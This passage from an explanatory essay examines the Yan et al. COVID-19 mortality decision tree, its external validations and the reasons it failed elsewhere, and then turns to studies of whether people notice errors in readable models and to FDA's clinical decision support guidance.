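The tree first tests whether a patient's LDH is above 365 units per litre, and predicts death if it is. Otherwise, it predicts survival if CRP is below 41.2 milligrams per litre. For the remaining patients, it predicts survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of the white cells, and death if they don't.

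A hypothetical patient has an LDH of 310, a CRP of 90 and 12% lymphocytes. The patient passes the tree's first test, on LDH, but fails the next two, on CRP and lymphocytes, so the tree predicts death. It would predict survival if the lymphocytes were 16%. If the LDH were 370, it would predict death whatever the other results were.

The last two questions form an "A or B" rule, so their order is no guide to which test matters more.

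A doctor could see from the drawing that the tests make medical sense, and other studies support that judgement. *Clinical characteristics and a decision tree model to predict death outcome* describes a separate tree for severely ill patients in Wuhan. It also uses LDH and CRP, along with the ratio of another kind of white cell to lymphocytes. *Time-to-Death Longitudinal Characterization of Clinical Variables and Longitudinal Prediction of Mortality*, a two-centre study, lists all three of Yan's tests among the earliest predictors of death.

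A doctor could also have noticed that the tree leaves out age. In the Wuhan records, patients who died were 68.8 years old on average and survivors were 50.2, according to *An early warning tool for predicting mortality risk of COVID-19 patients* (2020).

Readers can also see how coarse the tree's answers are. *Do not forget interaction* (2020) objects that the tree gives a prediction without a probability, and that a patient with an LDH of 364 may be in far more danger than one with 64. The tree's first split puts both patients on the same branch and a patient with 366 on the other.

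### From 485 patients to three questions

The team had records of 485 patients from the Wuhan region, and used 375 to develop the tree and 110 to test it. The 375 were adults with blood samples taken between 10 January and 18 February 2020. The team excluded pregnant or breast-feeding women and anyone with more than 20% of their data missing.

*An Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict the Mortality of COVID-19 Patients* began with 73 blood markers. The team built ensembles of trees with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, to see which markers contributed most. It repeated this in 100 rounds of cross-validation and settled on three markers.

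An ensemble would have been unreadable, so the team used XGBoost to grow a single tree from those three tests. The team could use only the 351 patients who had results for all three. It trained the tree on 70% of these patients and checked it on the other 30%, using each patient's last complete blood sample.

The finished tree was right about 107 of the 110 test patients, or 97%. It predicted all 13 deaths and wrongly predicted death for three of the 97 survivors.

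Doctors took part in developing this tree. The team included engineers and staff of Tongji Hospital, where the patients were treated. In the team's follow-up study, Li Yan helped conceive the work and collect the records, three colleagues found the model, and every author reviewed the paper. This list of contributions can't show whether anyone on the medical side questioned the decision to use patients' last blood samples, which turned out to matter a great deal.

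### Ten days ahead, counted backwards

Yan's team claimed that the tree could predict a patient's outcome about ten days in advance with more than 90% accuracy. To measure this, they took all 251 complete blood samples from the 110 test patients and counted how many days before death or discharge each sample was taken.

*Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* criticizes the method because many of the samples were taken close to the outcome, when prediction is easy, and these raised the overall accuracy. Suppose 200 samples come from the last three days and the tree is right about 97% of them, while 20 come from around the tenth day and it is right about 70%. The pooled accuracy is about 95%, which is a poor guide to how accurate the tree is around the tenth day.

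In the same paper, the tree's F1 score was 0.97 one day before the outcome and 0.68 at 17 days. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

A doctor at the bedside also can't count back from the day of death or discharge, because nobody knows yet when it will come. The tree was built from samples taken near the end of patients' stays. By then, patients about to go home have usually recovered and the bodies of those about to die are failing, so telling the two groups apart is much easier than judging a new arrival.

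Another model was also less accurate further ahead of death. *Time-to-Death Longitudinal Characterization* reports an area under the curve of 0.80 to 0.99 in the last four days before death, but only above 0.70 five to ten days before. It also reports that prediction from admission data was relatively poor.

Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, objects to sorting patients into dead and alive, because this treats someone who dies tomorrow like someone who dies in three weeks. That difference could be the main thing a hospital short of beds needs to know.

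### A thousand versions of the tree

Other researchers used the public data and code to find out how much the tree depended on chance. They repeated the final training step 1,000 times, each time with a different random 70% of the patients. They kept the same three tests and tried every resulting tree on the same 110 test patients.

The trees were consistently good at recognising survivors but varied widely in predicting deaths. Precision, the share of predicted deaths that happened, averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. The share of actual deaths that the trees predicted averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.62, where a tree missed five of the 13 deaths, to 1.

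The published tree had scored 0.81 and 1, the highest values in the two ranges. A single random split can produce such scores by luck, so Yan's team did not necessarily search many trees for the best one. But a hospital that repeated their procedure should have expected a worse tree, probably one that missed about one death in seven.

Some of the variation comes from the instability that Breiman described, and some from the small test set. The test set has 13 deaths, so each one changes the score by almost eight percentage points. Even 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of only about 75%, so it is less certain than PECARN's result for younger children.

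The researchers also noticed that 45% of the training patients (159 of 351) had died, compared with 12% of the test patients. *Predictive Models of Mortality for Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19*, which used the same records, suggests that deaths were so common because Tongji Hospital took more of the city's severe and critical cases. The death rate was much lower in the Netherlands, where *COVID outcome prediction in the emergency department* reports that 10.8% of 5,831 patients in the first wave died within 28 days of admission.

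A high death rate in the training data makes a leaf more likely to be labelled "dies". Suppose a leaf collects 20% of all the patients who die and 10% of those who survive. In the Wuhan training data that would be about 32 deaths and 19 survivors, so the leaf's label is "dies". At a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients die, the same leaf would hold 20 deaths and 90 survivors, and the right label would be "survives". The blood tests work equally well in both places, but at the second hospital the tree would be wrong about 90 of the 110 patients at that leaf.

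### Tests on other patients

Quanjel and colleagues in the Netherlands and Dupuis and colleagues in France published tests of the tree in the journal where it had appeared. A group in New York did the same in a comment titled *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021). Yan's team replied to the critics in the same journal.

Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues (2022), in *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, later ran the tree on both the Dutch and the French records. Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, tried it on patients from two hospitals in Delhi. Chang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Validation and refinement of two interpretable models for coronavirus disease 2019*, used 944 patients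 from three hospitals in Wuhan itself. Their results can be set beside the original test:

| Patients | Deaths the tree predicted | Survivors it wrongly predicted would die | Share of predicted deaths that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, original test | 13 of 13 | 3 of 97 | 81% |
| Wuhan, three hospitals, last blood tests | 73 of 79 | 44 of 865 | 62% |
| Wuhan, three hospitals, first blood tests | 69 of 79 | 145 of 865 | 32% |
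| Delhi | 22 of 25 | 33 of 95 | 40% |
| Netherlands | 53 of 61 | 147 of 244 | 27% |
| France, intensive care | 39 of 42 | 61 of 74 | 39% |

The Dutch and French counts were calculated from percentages. Chatterjee and colleagues label the relevant columns "sensitivity" and "specificity", but their figures for Yan's tree match two other measures, the share of survival predictions that were right and the share of death predictions that were right. A reader who took the headings literally could think the tree found only 26.5% of the Dutch deaths, when it found 87%.

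The second column is encouraging, since the tree predicted at least 87% of the deaths in every place listed. Its predictions of survival were also fairly reliable in most places. They were right for 62 of 65 patients in Delhi and 97 of 105 in the Netherlands.

The tree predicted death for too many patients. Yan's team had hoped it would help crowded hospitals "to quickly prioritize patients", as quoted in Asian Scientist's *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19 Death Risk*. But it predicted death for 200 of 305 patients in the Netherlands and 100 of 116 in France, which would give a doctor with ten free beds very little help in choosing who should get them. In the French group, 39% of the patients predicted to die did so, compared with 36% of all patients, so the prediction added almost no information.

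### Why the cut-offs didn't travel

The two rows from Chang's team give the clearest evidence about timing, because the patients and the tree are the same and only the blood samples differ. The tree wrongly predicted 44 deaths from each patient's last results and 145 from the first results after admission. Doctors have the first results when they decide where a new patient should go. Chang and colleagues add that the last results come too late for any treatment to change the outcome.

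Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a mistake. Chang's team describe patients who were seriously ill on admission, with abnormal blood results, but recovered after long hospital stays. A model that predicted on the first day that they would die was wrong about the outcome, but it may have been right that they were in danger.

The patients also differed. Chatterjee's team give the spread of each blood test result among survivors, which shows where the tree went wrong. In the Wuhan records, three-quarters of the survivors had an LDH of 312 or less, below the cut-off of 365. The survivors also had plenty of lymphocytes, with a median of 24%.

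At least a quarter of the Dutch survivors had an LDH of 433 or more, so the tree predicted death for them at the root. It also predicted death for many of the others, because their CRP was too high and their share of lymphocytes too low. The median CRP among Dutch survivors was 66, well above the cut-off of 41.2. Their median share of lymphocytes was 15%, so the cut-off of 14.7%, which in Wuhan had separated survivors from patients who died, split the Dutch survivors roughly in half.

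In French intensive care, the median LDH among survivors was 389, so more than half of them were above the tree's first cutoff. The other two tests didn't separate survivors from those who died either. Median lymphocytes were 9% in both groups, and CRP was similarly high. This makes sense, because the tests separate very ill patients from recovering ones, and patients entering intensive care are all very ill and have not yet recovered.

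Delhi had a different problem, which no reader could have found by looking at the tree. Laboratories measure LDH with two kinds of kit that give different numbers. The normal range is 240 to 480 with the kit used in Delhi and 135 to 250 with the one that Yan's team in Wuhan most likely used. The tree's cut-off of 365 is therefore far above normal on the Wuhan kit but in the middle of the normal range on the Delhi kit. Lining up the two ranges, a healthy reading of 200 on the Wuhan kit corresponds to about 375 on the Delhi kit. A hospital that used the tree without converting its results could have predicted death for healthy people.

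Makhija's team did convert them. They credit the warning to Reeve and Twomey, who had written to the journal about the laboratory side of such models. Spotting the problem required knowledge of laboratory methods, so a lung specialist could easily have missed it.

The Delhi evaluation has its own weaknesses. Only 120 of the 841 patients had results for all three tests, and doctors may well have ordered the full set mainly for people they were worried about. If so, the result doesn't represent the hospitals' patients as a whole. The missing data also show a practical limit of the tree. Although it is easy to read, most of the Delhi patients lacked at least one of the three results it uses.

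Accuracy among the survivors also depended heavily on how ill they had been. The tree was right about 21 of the 23 with mild symptoms and 31 of the 42 with moderate ones, but only 10 of the 30 with severe ones, the patients a doctor would be least sure about.

The table shows much the same pattern in the Delhi and Dutch data, with most deaths predicted and many false alarms. Makhija and colleagues thought their findings were the opposite of the Dutch ones, because they had found the tree good at predicting deaths and poor at predicting survival, while the Dutch team reported the reverse. They suggested several reasons, including genetic differences between populations in LDH levels, but the contradiction probably comes from two ways of counting. The tree predicted 88% of the deaths in Delhi, which makes it look good at predicting deaths. But only 40% of the people it predicted would die did,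 which makes it look bad.

They made a similar mistake when they compared their 88% with the 81% from Yan's original test. The 81% was a precision, and the comparable Delhi figure is 40%. Genetics may affect LDH, but they used it partly to explain a difference that didn't exist.

### Age alone, and other rivals

Chatterjee's team also compared the tree with a model that used nothing except the patient's age. The measure was the area under the curve:

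| Records | Yan's tree | Age alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 0.868 | 0.833 |
| Netherlands | 0.633 | 0.775 |
| France, intensive care | 0.552 | 0.645 |

Age alone did clearly better than the tree in the Netherlands. The differences in the other two groups could be due to chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the tree, because this measure rewards models that rank patients finely, and the tree gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Still, it counts against the tree that its three blood tests did worse than age alone. A doctor who asked in May 2020 why the tree left out age would have been asking a good question.

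In *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021) compared eight published models, all from China, on recent admissions to their own hospital in Chicago. The best was an equation, also from Wuhan, that used only age, LDH and CRP and had an area under the curve of 0.89. Yan's tree scored 0.69, and the margins of error of the two don't overlap.

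Both models are small, use data from Wuhan in the same months, and share two of their three inputs, so neither simplicity nor the other hospitals' distance from Wuhan can explain the tree's failure. The equation includes age and raises the predicted risk gradually as LDH rises, so it still ranks patients sensibly at a hospital with generally higher LDH readings. Given the same readings, the tree predicts that a large number of patients will die.

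Galanter and colleagues give nearly the same explanation. LDH averaged 386 in their test group, above the cut-off, so the tree predicted death for a large share of patients at the first question. They report that the tree also did poorly in a London group, where LDH averaged 395. They put the Wuhan average at 274, which looks too low because the spread given by Chatterjee's team implies at least 295. Galanter's explanation doesn't depend on the exact figure.

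*Do not forget interaction* makes the same case using Yan's three tests. It combines them in an equation that gives a probability, and reports better results than the tree's on the same kind of data. The paper acknowledges that its sample was small.

*Real-time Prediction of COVID-19 related Mortality using Electronic Health Records* (Schwab, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) compared its own new warning system with Yan's tree and other models on two much larger test groups, of 14,215 and 5,005 patients. The new system did better at nearly every point in time. But 71% of the first group and 61% of the second had no LDH result, and over 96% of both had no result for high-sensitivity CRP, a test that Yan's team had thought any hospital could easily do. A program filled the gaps with estimates. Because the tree was tested on these estimates for most patients, the comparison is less informative than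 its size suggests.

Chang's team tried the obvious fix, which was to retrain the tree on local patients. They used half of their 944 patients for training and the other half for testing. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 93.2%, which they present as a great improvement. But 432 of the 472 test patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right 91.5% of the time. The new tree predicted 20 of the 40 deaths in the test group, while the old one had predicted 35. As with chest pain, whether the new tree is better depends on how much worse a missed death is than a false alarm.

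New models that use the same blood tests can also perform poorly on later patients. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* combined the three tests with age and sex. The model's area under the curve was 0.91 on the patients used to build it but only 0.60 in one of two later groups.

### How experts responded

Some of the first reactions were favorable. The American cardiologist Eric Topol shared the paper on 14 May 2020 and called it "a nice example of machine learning deconvoluting risk markers". Links Medicus' *LDH, Lymphocyte Count, and C-reactive protein can Predict Mortality in Covid-19* (2020) reproduced his post for its medical readers. We can't tell from a short post how closely he had read the study, but he was praising the choice of blood tests, which a doctor can judge on sight and which has held up reasonably well.

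Other experts checked the tree thoroughly, and its simplicity helped them. Galanter's team found 41 papers with suitable models, but could test the models from only eight on the hospital's patients. The other papers gave too little detail or used data the hospital didn't have. Yan's tree was among the eight because anyone can run it with just its three cut-offs. A published equation with its coefficients would have worked just as well, but many papers didn't print theirs.

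The checking was also joint work. In Delhi, the doctors gathered and prepared the records, researchers at an engineering institute analysed them, and an anaesthetist helped write the paper. They needed patients with known outcomes to find the main faults, because studying the three questions more carefully would not have revealed them.

Yan's team also dropped the tree. Their next model used the same three blood tests in an equation that gives a risk score, and was trained on 1,479 patients at Tongji Hospital. They wrote that cut-offs can mislead when a patient's result is close to one, as critics had said of the tree. They tested the score at two other hospitals, where death rates were 58% and under 1%, and acknowledged that patients outside China might differ.

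None of these studies describes a hospital using the tree to decide anyone's care. Galanter's team thought it likely that many hospitals had built early COVID-19 models into their guidelines, but named no example. All the tests of the tree used records of patients whose outcomes were already known. The tree would still be at Level IV, not ready for use on patients, on the scale that emergency doctors use to grade decision rules.

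## Whether people catch the mistakes of a model they can read

The researchers who found the faults in the COVID-19 tree had records of patients whose outcomes they knew. A doctor using a model on a new patient doesn't know the outcome, so they can catch a mistake only by noticing that the prediction looks wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether being able to read a model makes such mistakes easier to notice, and found that it can make them harder to notice. They tested 3,800 members of the public, using linear formulas rather than trees. They registered their hypotheses before each of their four experiments, so they couldn't fit them to the results afterwards.

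### Pricing apartments with the formula shown or hidden

The participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway, along with the model's predicted price. The simpler of the two models was

price = a constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

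The other model used all eight facts. After rounding, the two models gave the same price for all but one of the apartments. In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Four groups had either the short or the long model, with its formula visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Any difference between the four groups with a model therefore came almost entirely from how the team presented the model.

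Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning what each had sold for, and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

The last two apartments were odd. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the team had invented, had three. The formula doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced both. It added $700,000 for the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms.

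People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the long model with its formula hidden. They would have done better to accept the model's prices, which were more accurate on these apartments than their own.

People with a model overpriced the invented apartment compared with the group that had none. Those who could see the model's formula overpriced it more, staying closer to the model's inflated price than those who couldn't. For the other odd apartment, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but the people who saw it made less accurate final estimates.

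The other three experiments varied the conditions:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Were people who saw the formula worse at correcting the big mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original version | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

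The harm was modest where it appeared. The test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the formula would be closer to the wrong price about 55 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the formula made no difference.

### Distraction rather than trust

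Only weak evidence suggests that people stopped checking the visible formula because they trusted it more. In the first experiment, people with the short visible formula were slightly more confident in the model than people with the long hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The difference wasn't significant in the second experiment, and people didn't follow the more readable model more closely on ordinary apartments in either one.

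The third experiment measured obedience in another way, as the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the short visible formula as for the long hidden one. Telling people that the hidden model's advice came from a human expert rather than a model also made no significant difference.

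Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. Someone multiplying bathrooms by $350,000 may not notice that three bathrooms is strange for a one-bedroom apartment. The procedure may have added to the problem, because in the first two experiments people gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's price still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had accurately guessed the model's price, which was much too high, while those who didn't had often guessed lower because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

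The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and used only the short formula. It had two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The smaller was 350 square feet, so the formula added $1,050,000 for its bathrooms and $350,000 for its floor area. People who saw the formula still did worse, so the guessing step can't be the whole explanation. But when people saw a message in red saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, everyone's estimates improved and the gap between the groups was no longer significant. The gap may not have vanished completely for the smaller apartment, where people who saw the formula still seem to have done worse.

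This is fairly good evidence that people overlooked the problem, since a short reminder to look at the apartment wouldn't have helped much if they had decided to believe the model. It also suggests two easy remedies, flagging unusual cases and having people write down their own answer first. In the first two experiments, people who saw the long formula were the worst at guessing the model's output and had the largest errors on ordinary apartments, though the team hadn't planned that comparison.

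Transparency did help in some ways. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the short formula began giving first estimates close to the model's prices before seeing those prices. They had apparently learned how much the model added for a bathroom, much as the hospital residents learned the key facts in their heart attack aid. The researchers also used the formula to find the model's weakness. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms, so they invented apartments that would expose this. A visible formula seems much more useful to someone looking for a model's flaws than to someone pricing one apartment after another.

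It is unclear how much of this applies to trees. A path through a small tree involves no multiplication, so it may distract people less. A tree also predicts the average of real past sales, so it can't keep adding $350,000 for every bathroom. But a tree that used only bathrooms and floor area would give its reader no more reason to think about bedrooms than the formula did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say their results might differ in other cases, including those with decision trees or domain experts.

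A smaller experiment with neural networks had a similar result, although participants couldn't see how the network had reached each answer. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Short videos described the network's design, its training data, its accuracy and the numbers behind each recommendation. All four kinds of information made people more likely to follow the recommendations, right or wrong. People, including those who knew about machine learning, also followed wrong advice on questions that most people got right unaided, even when the numbers indicated low confidence.

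### Reading more into a tree than it shows

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. In the study, 99 people saw explanations of a decision tree and the other 101 saw explanations of a logistic regression. Both models classed people as being at high or low risk of a chronic disease. The tree used three of the seven available measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI), and was 77% accurate. The regression used all seven and was 81% accurate.

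Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to tell. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements, so the correct answer for the other was "impossible to tell". For example, a bar chart of feature importance showed that the tree didn't use insulin, so the statement that insulin didn't affect its predictions was true. But the chart didn't show whether a higher BMI raised or lowered the predicted risk.

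| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how two measurements change one person's prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| A change that would reverse one person's prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The tree or formula itself | 50% | about 27% |

These figures combine the tree and the regression, and the three approximate ones are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. The map and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, but people were also most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. This pattern holds across kinds of explanation but not across kinds of people, since participants who were good at the first sort of statement were about as bad as everyone else at the second.

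Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so most of the scores in the last column are worse than chance. On average, people chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times. This may be partly a habit from quizzes, where questions normally have an answer. But the mistake about BMI probably arose because most people know that a high BMI is unhealthy and naturally assume that the model treats it that way. Experts have far more knowledge of this kind to fill gaps with, as the geologists in Istanbul did when they explained their landslide ranking.

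People who drew unsupported conclusions from the bar chart, or from the tree or formula itself, were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

In this study, only about half the answers about what the tree or formula showed were correct, and participants rated this explanation the hardest to understand. The odds of recognising what an explanation left open were about 1.4 times higher for people with the regression than for people with the tree, though this difference was only just statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misinterpret models that look easy.

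One of their statements, that blood pressure had the most impact on one person's prediction, is also debatable. The researchers counted "cannot infer" as correct, and they report that people tended to choose the feature at the root, as in the study by Bell and colleagues. Choosing it is a mistake, but a full tree lets a careful reader work out which changes would alter a person's prediction, so trying to answer wasn't foolish.

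The participants saw explanations only of correct predictions, so the study shows how people read too much into a sound model, but not whether they would catch a wrong prediction. Explanations can also help people understand trees. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which people understood a decision tree best when told why it had reached its answer, rather than why it hadn't reached another.

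### How clinicians decide when to believe a model

There is some evidence that explanations can mislead doctors too, although doctors might be better at noticing an unusual patient than members of the public are at noticing an unusual apartment. Suresh and colleagues cite a clinical study in which more detailed explanations made physicians trust a decision aid more, even when its suggestions were wrong. They don't say whether the aid was a decision tree.

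Interviews with hospital staff show more about how clinicians say they decide, but not how often they are right. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one hospital about a system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system computes a risk score from many measurements over time and isn't a readable tree. None of the 20 fully understood it. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, which is how the hospital's previous alarm worked and roughly how a tree works.

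This didn't bother them much. They didn't expect understanding the logic behind an alert to change their decisions, and they rarely had time to explore details such as which factors had mattered most. They trusted the system because they had watched it work, a colleague or head of department had recommended it, or they had seen how its developers tested it. An emergency doctor wanted to know about the patients used to build and validate the system, and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". Asking that about the COVID-19 tree would have revealed its main weakness much faster than studying its three cut-offs.

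Trusting a system on a colleague's word is close to deference, but the clinicians said they went with their own judgement when they disagreed with an alert. They had good reason to, because in a later evaluation at five hospitals, only 38% of the alerts that clinicians assessed turned out to be sepsis. The system at this hospital also raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, so doctors could check its conclusion at the bedside even though they couldn't read its reasoning.

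Still, several of the clinicians worried that others would rely on such tools and stop assessing patients, and one said they had already seen this happen. People usually notice over-reliance in colleagues more quickly than in themselves, so it may be more common than the interviews suggest.

Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers about a system that shows the main reasons for its ratings. It marks each hospital patient green, yellow or red for the risk of getting worse. Users can click to see five groups of factors and how much each contributed. Schwartz and colleagues say the model combines machine learning with analysis of written notes, and don't call it a tree.

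These clinicians cared about the explanation, and one doctor described using it to decide whether to believe a score. But they also trusted the system more when it agreed with them, and some trusted it less when it disagreed. One nurse said a green score for a patient they were worried about could damage their trust.

That is a sensible way to catch gross errors, but it makes clinicians most likely to dismiss the model when it disagrees with them, which is the only time it can improve their decisions. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because this system bases its predictions partly on what nurses write and how often they check on the patient. If a worried nurse writes more notes and the score turns red, the score may largely reflect the nurse's own concern. The nurse who mentioned the green score also said that a red one could be evidence that a patient needed treatment, which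 would count the same worry twice.

In her Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), Simkute concludes that experts either rely too much on AI systems or refuse to use them. She found that they often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task, but that explanations can also lead to over-reliance. The doctors who made no visible use of the chest-pain tree were not unusual. According to Henry and colleagues, users of most hospital alert systems respond to only 6 to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns staff to deal with them.

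### An exemption in US law that depends on independent review

US law treats clinical software differently if a professional can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, software must meet all four conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Three of these are that it must not analyse medical images or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor, it must work with medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional.

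Under the fourth condition, the developer must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations". The stated aim is that the professional should not "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not whether clinicians carry out the review or find the mistakes when they do. A small decision tree seems ideal for meeting it, because the tree's whole basis seems to fit on a page. But the apartment experiments are a reason to worry that clinicians could have the whole tree in front of them and still miss its mistakes, since everyone who could see the formula in those experiments had the complete basis for each price.

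In its current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, FDA recommends that developers do much more than make their software's logic visible. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law. FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it needs and how they built and tested it. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients, whether the developers kept separate data for testing, and how well the software performed in clinical studies.

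A drawing of a tree leaves out most of these things. A doctor who knew that the COVID-19 tree was built from the last blood samples of patients in one region could have guessed that it might fail on newly admitted patients elsewhere. The guidance is therefore a clear improvement on assuming that a readable model needs no explanation, but it still relies on busy clinicians to read the explanation.

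The guidance also addresses automation bias, which it defines as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. This bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the software didn't prompt them. FDA says the bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because there isn't enough time to consider other information. It therefore doesn't regard software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as meeting the fourth condition. A program based on the chest-pain tree would probably fail that condition for this reason, however easy it was to read. FDA could then regulate the program as a device, which is different from banning it.

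FDA has moved its concern about over-reliance from the third condition to the fourth. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, which covers the 2022 version, describes automation bias under the third condition, on giving recommendations. FDA then thought the bias might be more likely when software gave a single answer instead of a list of options. The National Law Review explains that the 2026 guidance removes most of the wording under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, and that FDA now considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth.

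FDA has also relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This matters for decision trees, which normally give one answer per patient. The change is reasonable when there is only one good option, because adding bad ones wouldn't help. But it makes the clinician's review more important, since the clinician has no alternative to compare the answer with.

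Two of the agency's recommendations fit the experimental evidence well. It advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the facts most important to the decision first, with further detail available when needed. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient values, which is similar to the red message that helped people price the odd apartments.

The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition. A useful test would include some patients for whom the software is badly wrong and count how many clinicians notice the error.
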